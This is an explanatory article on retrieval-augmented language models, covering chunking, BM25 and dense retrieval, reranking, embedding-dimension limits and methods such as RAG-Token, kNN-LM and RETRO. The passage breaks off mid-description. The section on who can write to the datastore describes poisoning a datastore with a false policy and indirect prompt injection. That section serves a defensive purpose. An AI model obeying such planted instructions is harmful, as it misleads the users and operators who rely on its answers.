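# Retrieval-Augmented Language Models: How They Work, the Risks of Untrusted Sources, and Their Use in Coding

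## What retrieval adds to a language model

When someone asks a retrieval-augmented language model a question, it looks up text in an external collection, or datastore, and answers from that text as well as from what it learned in training. The datastore can hold text, code or records. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Companies now use RAG in search engines, virtual assistants, customer-support chatbots and tools that answer questions about internal documents, according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025).

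### What the weights hold

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, write this as $p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$.

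Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. In the process, the weights come to store facts. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BERT, an earlier model trained to fill in blanks, which correctly supplies "pound" as the currency of the United Kingdom. Knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric memory. The paper describes two drawbacks: it is hard to tell what a network has stored or where, and the network's size limits how much it can store.

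Models also recall facts less reliably when those facts appear less often in training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a conference tutorial by Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), gives three examples. Millions of documents mention that Obama was the 44th US president, and models learn this reliably. Thousands mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and models sometimes recall it. Only a handful name the architect of the Hallgrímskirkja church in Iceland, and models often make up an answer. Even when a fact is stored in a model's weights, the model may fail to recall it when a question calls for it.

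A language model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For OpenAI's GPT-5, that was September 2024. The cutoff is less exact than a single date suggests, because the training text covers some subjects more fully and up to a later date than others.

Besides its weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, a model works from its context window, the text it can read at once. The window's contents change with every request. They include the user's request, the conversation so far, any standing instructions from the company that runs the system, and any supplied documents. Retrieval depends on the model's ability to use facts in its context window that were not in its training data.

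A language model's training text does not include a company's private files or news published after training ended. A larger model may well retain more of the obscure facts in that text, but increasing its size does not add the missing information.

### A refund question from start to finish

Suppose a retailer shortened its refund window from 30 days to 14 last week. An employee asks the company's assistant whether a customer can still get a refund on headphones she bought three weeks ago.

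The company's policies, manuals and notices make up the datastore. Before he asked his question, software had split each document into passages, also called chunks. Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia as their datastore and split it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Oche and colleagues note that a passage needs enough context to be useful but must be small enough to match a narrow question and fit in the context window. Splitting at a fixed length is quick, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, warn that it breaks off text mid-thought. In a refund policy, this could easily separate a rule from the exception that follows it.

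A neural network then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Oche and colleagues give the example of a query about "financial earnings" that retrieves a passage about "quarterly revenue", even though the two phrases share no words. In the same way, "get her money back" can retrieve a passage headed "Refunds". The system stores the embeddings in an index, a data structure that makes the datastore quick to search.

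When the policy changed, someone at the company replaced the old document, and the system split, embedded and indexed the new one. Nobody retrained the model. But if a copy of the old policy remains in a forgotten folder, the datastore holds both versions and a search may return either. Dong and colleagues note that old information can mislead a model even when the model also has current evidence.

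When a user asks a question, the retriever, which ranks passages for a query, embeds it and returns the passages with the nearest embeddings. Many systems also match keywords or re-order the results with a slower, more accurate model. Perhaps three to five passages remain.

Software then places the retrieved passages in the context window with the question, typically with a label on each and an instruction to answer from them. The generator, which is the language model that writes the answer, predicts tokens as before, but its context now includes a sentence about a 14-day limit. This makes it likely to answer "No, the limit is now 14 days" and cite section 2 of the refund policy. The employee can open section 2 to check, and should do so if the sum is large, because a citation does not guarantee that the passage supports the answer.

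The model still relies heavily on parametric memory to parse the question and to work out that three weeks is more than 14 days. Sometimes the answer comes from parametric memory too. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, presumably by drawing on its weights. This is unhelpful when the search misses the new policy and the model gives a plausible-sounding answer instead.

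Without retrieval, the same model has only the question and its weights. It may reply that it does not know the company's policy. It may give a typical retailer's policy, such as a plausible 30 days, because its training text contains many of those. Or, if the company published its old policy before the knowledge cutoff, the model may reproduce that policy, which was correct until last week. Researchers call a fluent but false or unsupported answer a hallucination. Tang and colleagues add that even when a model without retrieval is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports its answer.

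Models differ in how often they decline to answer and how often they invent an answer. Dong and colleagues report results from CRAG, a 2024 benchmark of about 4,400 factual questions. Without retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo answered 34% correctly and 14% wrongly, and gave no answer to 53%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was right about as often (32%) but wrong twice as often (29%). Both models are now old, and the questions concerned public facts. If a question concerned a private policy that changed last week, a model without retrieval could answer correctly only by luck.

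Retrieval adds new ways for a system to fail. It may skip the search because the question looks easy, write a poor query, or fetch the wrong document, such as a repair policy when the user asked about refunds. It may also find the right passage but discard it while trimming the results, or keep the passage but misinterpret it when generating the answer. Wrong answers look much the same whichever failure caused them, so Dong and colleagues recommend testing each stage separately.

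### Why not train the model on the policy, or paste it in?

The company could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new text so that its weights change. Tang and colleagues object that this requires access to the weights, which black-box commercial models don't provide, that the cost grows with the amount of data, and that the extra training degrades the model's existing abilities. A fine-tuned model also has no source to cite, and the company would have to fine-tune it again when a policy changed. Fine-tuning is better suited to changing behaviour. The tutorial's comparison gives style and format as its best use, so a company might sensibly fine-tune for its house tone and retrieve its policies.

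Researchers have also tried to edit single facts in the weights. ROME, a method that Dong and colleagues date to 2023, overwrites one association and leaves the rest alone. They report that it succeeds more than 90% of the time on the edited fact, but less than 30% of the time on facts implied by the edit. This is a problem for the refund policy, because the employee asked about something that follows from the number of days, not the number itself. Repeated edits also degraded the model. A newer method, MOSE (2026), stays numerically stable past 4,000 edits, but users still cannot trace an edited model's facts to their sources.

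Pasting the whole policy into the chat is much closer to retrieval, because both put the text in the model's input. If the policy is two pages long and the employee knows where to find it, pasting works fine and a retrieval system would add little. Pasting becomes a problem when he does not know which of several thousand documents matters, or when the relevant ones do not fit. Even when they fit, the model may overlook some of the text. Dong and colleagues describe models that attend to the beginning and end of a long context and miss evidence in the middle. Retrieval adds a way to choose a few passages from a collection too large to read.

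### From REALM to search agents

Two 2020 papers set the pattern. In REALM, Guu and colleagues at Google Research trained a retriever together with a language model, starting in pretraining, and rewarded the retriever for finding documents that made hidden words easier to predict. Lewis and colleagues then combined an existing retriever with a model that writes free text, whereas REALM could only pick out a span from a document. In December 2021 Borgeaud and colleagues presented RETRO, which retrieves from a database of 2 trillion tokens and feeds the results into the network's inner layers. The same month, *WebGPT* (2021) described a language model that answers questions using a web browser. By 2024 commercial chat assistants commonly included search, and the CRAG benchmark compared Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced, ChatGPT Plus and Perplexity on the same questions. Searches have since grown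 longer, and *AgentIR* (2026) describes "deep research" agents that often run more than 20 rounds of retrieval on one task.

The agents use the same stages as the older systems, but Tang and colleagues say they differ in who controls those stages. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when the system searches, while in agentic search the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. In the headphones example, an agent might read the refund policy, notice a reference to a separate rule for faulty goods, and search again for that rule. Having a search tool is not enough to produce this behaviour. Dong and colleagues cite results from BrowseComp, OpenAI's 2025 test of hard-to-find facts, on which GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% and a system built for deep research scored 51.5%.

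### Who can write to the datastore

Without retrieval, the answer about the headphones depends only on the people who produced the model and its training text, the company that writes the assistant's standing instructions, and the employee who asks. With retrieval, it also depends on everyone who can write to the datastore.

Lewis and colleagues presented it as an advantage that their model's external memory was "human-readable" and "human-writable". To test the effect of changing that memory, they listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and built an index from Wikipedia for each date. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders were from different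 years, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the change in its answers came from the index.

Last week's policy change reached the service desk this way, and an attacker could use the same route. Someone with edit rights could change 14 days to 90, or someone could upload a second "refund policy" to a shared folder that the system indexes. The employee may then receive a confidently worded answer with a working link to the false document, even though nobody has touched the model or the employee's question. An edit to the datastore takes effect as soon as the index updates, whereas an attack on the model's weights would have to get text into the training data and wait for a training run.

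Security engineers use the term trust boundary for the line between the parts of a system that its operator controls and the parts that others can influence. If a system indexes only a refund policy that three people in the legal department can edit, the boundary lies around those three accounts. Most datastores draw on more sources. Once the index includes customer emails, suppliers' PDFs or pages from the open web, the boundary runs through the datastore, and a retriever that ranks by relevance alone will pass text from outsiders to the model.

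The distinction is even weaker inside the context window, where the company's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages form one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark which is which, but they are tokens too, and nothing in next-token prediction forces the model to act on them. A planted passage can therefore supply a false fact or an instruction that the model follows as if the user had given it. Planting such an instruction is called indirect prompt injection.

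In 2020, Lewis and colleagues warned about error and bias in external sources, writing that Wikipedia, or any other source, would "probably never be entirely factual". Six years later, Dong and colleagues listed poisoned evidence, along with missing and stale evidence, as a failure that systems have to handle. Retrieval also helps defenders, because a system can record where each passage came from and who could have changed it, whereas *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that the provenance of knowledge in a model's weights is difficult to trace. An operator who finds the false refund policy can also delete it without retraining the model.

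## How relevant passages are found

A retriever selects the three to five passages that the generator receives from a datastore of perhaps millions. Most systems do this in stages, because the most accurate ranking method is too slow to run on every passage. Software first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. A fast ranking then picks a hundred or so candidates, and a slower, more accurate model re-orders only those, so it cannot recover a passage that the first ranking left out.

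### Splitting documents

Suppose the retailer's new policy reads: "Customers may return any product within 14 days for a full refund. This does not apply to earphones once the seal is broken." The software splits the text every 100 words, and one split falls between these two sentences. An employee asks whether a customer can get a refund on earphones she opened last week.

The first passage matches the question well. The second doesn't show what "this" refers to, and the word "refund" appears only in the first. The second does mention earphones, but so do dozens of product manuals. If it isn't among the final few passages selected, the generator receives a clear rule without the exception and answers yes, citing a passage that supports that answer.

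One partial remedy is to label each passage with its source. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of every 100-word passage. Another is to overlap the passages, so that each repeats the end of the one before. Karpukhin and colleagues saw no advantage in this, and Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that it raised indexing costs for no measurable benefit. In her tests, splitting at the ends of sentences was the most cost-effective method.

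Both papers tested overlap on questions with short factual answers, which often fit in one sentence. Overlap may well help more in a policy manual, where a rule and its exception often take two sentences. Splitting at sentence ends would not have helped with the earphones, because the cut already fell between two sentences.

A company can check for this kind of loss before anyone runs a search. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test that splits documents into chunks of 80, 100, 120 or 140 tokens and records whether the known answer survives each split. The same procedure discards chunks of fewer than 20 tokens, which could delete a short exception left over at the end of a refund policy.

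### Matching words

The older way to rank passages is to look for the query's words in them. The software builds an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word and how often the word occurs in each. It then has to score only the passages that contain at least one of the query's words.

The usual scoring formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a probabilistic model of relevance. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives the version in Lucene, a common search library, which simplifies to

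$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}w_t\,\frac{c_t}{c_t+k_1\lambda},\qquad w_t=\ln\frac{N+1}{n_t+0.5},\qquad \lambda=1-b+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the query $q$, and $d$ is the passage. The weight $w_t$, called inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. Here $N$ is the number of passages in the datastore, and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. If the retailer has 10,000 passages and 400 of them contain "refund", then "refund" has a weight of 3.2. "Earphones" appears in 20 passages and has a weight of 6.2, while "the" appears in 9,900 and has a weight of 0.01.

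The fraction after the weight measures how prominent the word is in this passage. The count $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs, and $\lambda$ adjusts for length by comparing the passage's length $\ell$ with the average length $\bar{\ell}$. The operator sets $k_1$, which limits the reward for repetition, and $b$, which controls the penalty for long passages. Karpukhin and colleagues used $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$. With those values, one mention in a passage of average length gives 0.53, two give 0.69 and ten give 0.92. One mention in a passage twice as long gives 0.44.

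A passage of average length therefore scores about 3.0 if it uses "refund" ten times and never uses "earphones", and about 5.0 if it uses each word once.

BM25 needs no training and works in many languages, which *BM25S* (2024) gives as reasons for its continued use. But it doesn't match synonyms. Karpukhin and colleagues use the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers. BM25 can match "lord" and "rings" in that passage, but it can't match "bad guy" with "villain".

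### Matching meaning

Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead of words. Lewis and colleagues used the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues had built, and Lewis and colleagues write the probability it assigns to passage $z$, given question $x$, as

$$p(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)\cdot\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}(z)$ is the passage's embedding and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ is the question's. Each is a list of 768 numbers produced by its own encoder, a neural network based on BERT. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The exponential makes every score positive, and $\propto$ means the scores still have to be divided by their total to give probabilities. Neither step changes the order of the passages. Since $\mathbf{d}(z)$ does not depend on the question, the system can compute it in advance for every passage in the datastore.

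The two encoders have to learn to place a question near the passages that answer it. Karpukhin and colleagues trained them on sets of one question $q$, one matching passage $p^+$ and several non-matching passages $p^-_j$. Training minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

where sim is the dot product. The loss falls when the matching passage scores higher and when the others score lower, so each training step adjusts both encoders in those directions.

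The choice of non-matching passages in training strongly affects retrieval accuracy. With seven random ones per question, the top five results contained the answer for 47.0% of development questions in Natural Questions. Karpukhin and colleagues then processed 128 questions at a time and used the matching passages of the other 127 as non-matching ones, which raised the figure to 55.8% with almost no extra computation. Adding a passage for each question that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer raised it to 65.8%. Random passages are too easy to reject, whereas these "hard negatives" train the encoders to distinguish a passage that holds the answer from one that is only on the right topic. Some supposed negatives do answer the question but lack a label, and *RocketQA* (2020) filters these out.

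On the Natural Questions test set, the trained retriever's top 20 passages included an answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, another question set, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the trained retriever's 63.2%. SQuAD's question writers were looking at the passage as they wrote, so they tended to reuse its words.

Lewis and colleagues found a similar split when they replaced the learned retriever in their RAG system with BM25. In the version that bases each whole answer on one passage at a time, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions and from 55.8% to 44.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. But BM25 was slightly better (75.1% against 74.5%) on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. They suggested that this was because FEVER's claims centre on named people and things, which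 suit word matching. These are development-set results from 2020, and embedding models have grown much larger since, but their weakness on exact names still matters to a retailer whose staff search by product code.

### Searching without checking every passage

Comparing one question with 21 million passages, each represented by 768 numbers, takes about 16 billion multiplications. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of them, but it may miss a few of the closest passages.

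Both 2020 systems used a method called Hierarchical Navigable Small World, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours to form a graph with several layers. The top layer holds a few embeddings with long links between them, and the bottom layer holds every embedding. A search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and drops a layer when no neighbour is closer than the current embedding. It reaches the right region in a few steps but can stop before finding the closest passage, so operators set how widely it explores.

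With this index in memory, Karpukhin and colleagues' server handled 995 questions a second. BM25 in Lucene handled 23.7 a second per processor thread, but it read its index from files, so the two speeds are not directly comparable. But embedding the passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and building the index took another 8.5 hours, while preparation with Lucene took about 30 minutes.

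Changing the passage encoder requires embedding the whole datastore again. Lewis and colleagues avoided this by keeping the passage encoder fixed and training only the question encoder and the generator.

### Combining two rankings

Since word matching and dense retrieval miss different passages, many systems run both. Their scores are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, define a passage's fused score as

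$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{k+r(d)}$$

where $R$ is the set of rankings, $r(d)$ is the passage's position in one of them, and $k$ is a constant, usually 60. Suppose passage A comes 1st in the BM25 list and 10th in the dense list, while passage B comes 3rd and 2nd:

- A scores $1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307$.
- B scores $1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320$.

B wins because both methods rank it well. With $k=0$, A would win by 1.10 to 0.83, because a first place would count for twice as much as a second. The constant limits how much one unusual ranking can affect the result. Cormack and colleagues found that its exact value was not critical. When they fused 30 rankings, the mean average precision was 0.2072 at $k=0$, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.2098 at 500. This measure is higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

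Their experiments predate neural retrieval, and combining two retrievers does not always beat using the better one alone. Karpukhin and colleagues used a different method, adding 1.1 times the dense retriever's dot product to the BM25 score. On SQuAD, the top 20 passages included an answer for 71.5% of questions, better than either retriever alone. On Natural Questions, the figure was 76.6%, slightly worse than dense retrieval alone.

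### Reading the question and passage together

An encoder has to summarise a passage before anyone has asked a question about it. A cross-encoder, a type of reranker, takes the question and the passage as one input, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other. It has a good chance of connecting "earphones she opened last week" in a question with "earphones once the seal is broken" in a passage.

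The reranker's score depends on both the question and the passage, so it can't be computed before the question is asked. Scoring all of Wikipedia would take 21 million runs of the network for each question, while scoring 100 candidates takes 100. The reranker could move the earphones exception from 40th place to 2nd, but only if the first ranking returned at least 40 passages.

### Measuring a retriever

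Recall at $k$ is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top $k$ results, averaged over the test questions. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage. If the first relevant passage comes 1st for one question, 4th for a second and never for a third, the mean reciprocal rank is $(1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42$.

The two measures can give very different scores for the same ranking. The earphones question has two relevant passages, the rule and the exception. If the rule ranks 1st and the exception 40th, the reciprocal rank is a perfect 1, but recall at 5 is 50%. Mean reciprocal rank suits questions that one passage can answer. Recall is safer for questions about policies, provided that whoever labels the test set marks the exception as relevant too.

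Labelling is the expensive part of evaluation, so some evaluators now use a language model to do it. *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance* (2026) reports a test with 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, in which a language model judged whether each chunk contained the answer. If the judge accepts a chunk that states a rule without its exception, a search that missed the exception would still get full marks.

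### What one embedding cannot represent

A single embedding is a list of numbers with a fixed length, called its dimension. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that this dimension limits which sets of passages a search can return.

In this argument, there are $n$ passages, and for every possible set of $k$ of them, some query should return exactly that set. All embeddings have length 1. To allow for noise, each passage in the set must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than each passage outside it, where $\gamma$ is a margin.

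Take two different sets, and two passages that each belong to only one of them. The query for the first set has to rank these two passages one way round and the query for the second has to rank them the other way round, both by the full margin. This forces the two query embeddings to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. A ball of radius $\gamma$ around each query therefore overlaps no other, and all the balls fit inside one of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, so there is room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ balls. Every set needs its own ball, which gives

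$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million passages, embeddings must have at least 52 dimensions for a search to be able to return every possible set of 10 passages, at least 425 for every set of 100, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Weller and colleagues say the largest research embeddings have about 4,096 dimensions and most of those used in web-scale search have under 1,000.

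An assistant that fetches five passages is far from this bound, and no real group of users asks for every possible set. The bound also depends heavily on the margin. The paper's appendix shows that, with infinitely precise numbers and no margin, about $2k$ dimensions would be enough for a collection of any size.

The bound is only a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also measured what an ideal encoder could do. They dropped the language model and adjusted the embeddings directly on the test answers, where each answer was a set of two documents. The embeddings could handle up to about 47 documents with 12 dimensions and about 626 with 45. A curve fitted to these results suggests a ceiling of 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096, but these estimates extrapolate from 45 dimensions to thousands.

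They then built LIMIT, a test in plain English. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A small version of the test contains only those 46 documents. The table gives recall in per cent.

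| Retriever | 50,000 documents, recall at 2 | 50,000 documents, recall at 100 | 46 documents, recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector, 4,096 dimensions) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector, 3,072 dimensions) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector, 4,096 dimensions) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

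Qwen3 scored highest of the six single-vector models on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, but almost lowest on LIMIT. A good score on common benchmarks therefore does little to show whether a model has this weakness.

The dimension bound does not explain these failures, though. The 46 documents fit in 12 dimensions, and the models had thousands. Promptriever's recall at 2 also fell from 54.3% to 3.0% on the same queries when the only change was added irrelevant documents. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that the theory does not imply that LIMIT itself needs a large dimension. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to learning, and reports that dense retrievers also often perform far below what their document embeddings would allow on realistic benchmarks. It also proves that for some collections, a broad class of training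 methods cannot efficiently learn a useful query encoder even when good query embeddings exist.

Training on similar data did not fix the problem either. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on LIMIT-style examples with different attributes, and its recall at 10 reached only 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, recall went above 98%, so the model could memorise the pairings but not learn the general skill.

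Multi-vector models recover much of the loss by keeping one embedding per token instead of one per passage. For each query token, they find the most similar token in the passage, then add up the similarity scores of these best matches. A passage that lists 40 excluded products then has a separate embedding for "earphones", whereas a single embedding has to blend all 40 products. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a proof that some patterns of relevance need an exponentially large embedding if each passage has only one, but only a moderately sized set if it has several. It also cautions that such proofs do not make multi-vector models better at every task. Multi-vector storage grows with the number of tokens, and scoring takes more computation.

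BM25 did best in the table because LIMIT's queries repeat the documents' exact words. *Latent Terms* (2026) reran the test and again found BM25 first, with multi-vector models close behind. But when Weller and colleagues replaced words in LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, leaving BM25 behind most of the single-vector models. A long exclusion list is a good reason to run word matching alongside embeddings, but staff who use different words from the policy still need the embeddings.

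The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them at once with all 46 documents. The test is easy for a model that reads the question and documents together, which is a reason to use reranking wherever the first stage can shortlist the right passages.

### Questions that need reasoning

Sometimes the relevant passage shares neither words nor an obvious topic with the question. BRIGHT, a benchmark with 1,384 queries, collects such cases. In one of its tasks, the system must find programming problems that can be solved with the same technique as a given problem, even if one is about coins and the other about staircases. *QReason* (2026), which uses BRIGHT to test a reranker that reasons about the query, describes mathematical queries where the relevant passage is a theorem not named in the query.

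Weller and colleagues left open whether multi-vector models would also work for this kind of search. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) presents a very small multi-vector model built for it. Another approach is to do the reasoning before the search. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, a language model proposes extra search terms, and the software checks in the inverted index whether each term occurs in the datastore and how rare it is. The software then runs a single weighted BM25 search using the original query and the terms that passed the check. In the earphones example, the model might add "hygiene" or "unsealed", which the employee would not have thought to type.

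## How retrieved text enters the generated answer

After a search, the system must combine a few ranked passages with a generator that predicts one token at a time. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods for doing this by where the retrieved text enters: the model's input, its inner layers, or its output probabilities. Most current systems paste the passages into the input without specifying how the model should use them. Earlier designs gave retrieved text an explicit weight or fed it into the network separately from the input.

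### Averaging over passages

Without retrieval, the probability that a model answers question $x$ with the $N$ tokens of $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})$$

where $y_{1:i-1}$ stands for the tokens it has already written. Lewis and colleagues ran the generator once for each retrieved passage $z$, with that passage joined to the question, and averaged the results. The weight of each passage is $p(z\mid x)$, the probability that the retriever assigns to it. They tried two ways of averaging, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token:

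$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer given each passage, then averages over the passages. RAG-Token averages over the passages at every token, then multiplies the token probabilities together. Both formulas are approximate because they sum over only the top-ranked passages.

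Suppose a shop gives store credit for electronics returned within 14 days and cash for furniture returned within 60 days. An employee asks about headphones, and the retriever gives the electronics page a weight of 0.6 and the furniture page 0.4. One wrong answer is "14 days, cash", treated here as two tokens, "14" and "cash". The generator gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the electronics page, and 0.2 and 0.8 with the furniture page.

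- RAG-Sequence: $0.6\times0.9\times0.1+0.4\times0.2\times0.8=0.118$
- RAG-Token: $(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2)\times(0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.8)=0.62\times0.38=0.236$

RAG-Token makes the wrong answer twice as likely, because it can take "14" from one page and "cash" from the other.

The results differ because RAG-Token keeps the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 after the first token, while RAG-Sequence in effect shifts weight towards the page that gave "14" the higher probability. The electronics page's weight rises to $0.54/0.62=0.87$ and the furniture page's falls to 0.13, so "cash" gets a probability of only 0.19.

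If "60" and "credit" are the only alternatives, the correct answer "14 days, credit" is still the most likely under both formulas, at 0.50 for RAG-Sequence and 0.38 for RAG-Token. But the two answers that mix the pages have a combined probability of 0.24 under RAG-Sequence and 0.47 under RAG-Token. (This assumes that the first token doesn't affect the second. A real generator reads "14" before it chooses the next token, which could make a mismatch less likely.)

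Mixing helps when an answer needs facts from several passages. Lewis and colleagues tested this by having the system write clues for the quiz show Jeopardy, which often contain two facts. RAG-Token did better than RAG-Sequence. For "Hemingway", it wrote a clue that named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, although each passage shown in the paper mentions only one of the novels. The passage that named a novel had the most influence on the first token of its title. After that, the influence of the passages evened out, apparently because the generator could finish the title from parametric memory. Without retrieval, the same generator completed the title when given only "The Sun".

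RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token performed about equally well on questions with short answers, correctly answering 44.5% and 44.1% of the Natural Questions benchmark. RAG-Sequence kept improving as the system retrieved more passages, while RAG-Token peaked at ten. Extra passages may have given RAG-Token more facts to combine wrongly.

RAG-Token is easier to run because its averaged probabilities work with standard text-generation software. RAG-Sequence needs a separate search for likely answers with each passage, plus extra runs to score any answer found with one passage but not another.

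Both formulas also let the system train its retriever without anyone labelling the right passages. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, which it can do by giving more weight to passages that make that answer likely. When Lewis and colleagues froze the retriever, accuracy on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0% to 41.2% for RAG-Sequence and from 43.5% to 37.8% for RAG-Token.

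### Borrowing the next token from similar text

kNN-LM, the method in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019), changes the model's output and leaves its input alone. It uses a datastore with one entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry pairs an embedding of the preceding text with that token. For example, one entry from "Customers may return headphones within 14 days" would pair an embedding of "Customers may return headphones within" with "14".

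Before each new token, the system embeds the text so far and finds the 1,024 entries with the closest embeddings. It turns their next tokens into a probability distribution, $p_{\text{kNN}}$, in which closer entries count for more. It then mixes this with the language model's own distribution, $p_{\text{LM}}$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible next token, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the retrieved entries give "14" a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.1, its probability in the mixture is 0.275 when $\lambda=0.25$ and 0.555 when $\lambda=0.65$.

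Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On a test set from Wikipedia, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though its datastore held only text the model had already trained on. It helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated the training text.

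The best value of $\lambda$ depended on how closely the test text matched the model's training data. It was 0.25 in the Wikipedia test and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books. In the second case, a datastore of books lowered perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, while a model trained on books reached 11.89.

An operator can therefore control how much the retrieved text counts by changing one number, $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ is the same for every token, so poor matches get as much total weight as good ones. The method also needs billions of entries for a collection the size of Wikipedia. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) calls this expensive. The lookup also adds time to every token, as *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) points out.

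### Reading passages in the inner layers

RETRO, the model that Borgeaud and colleagues built, retrieves chunks of 64 tokens instead of single tokens, which greatly reduces the number of entries. It processes a text as follows:

1. Software cuts the text into 64-token chunks, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 32 of them.
2. A fixed copy of BERT embeds each chunk, and the software finds the chunks in the datastore with the nearest embeddings. These are its neighbours. The datastore returns each neighbour together with its continuation, the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document.
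3. A small separate network, the encoder, reads each neighbour and its continuation. It also receives the main network's internal representation of the chunk that prompted the search.
4. The main network takes in the encoder's output through an operation called chunked cross-attention. This happens in every third layer, starting with the sixth.

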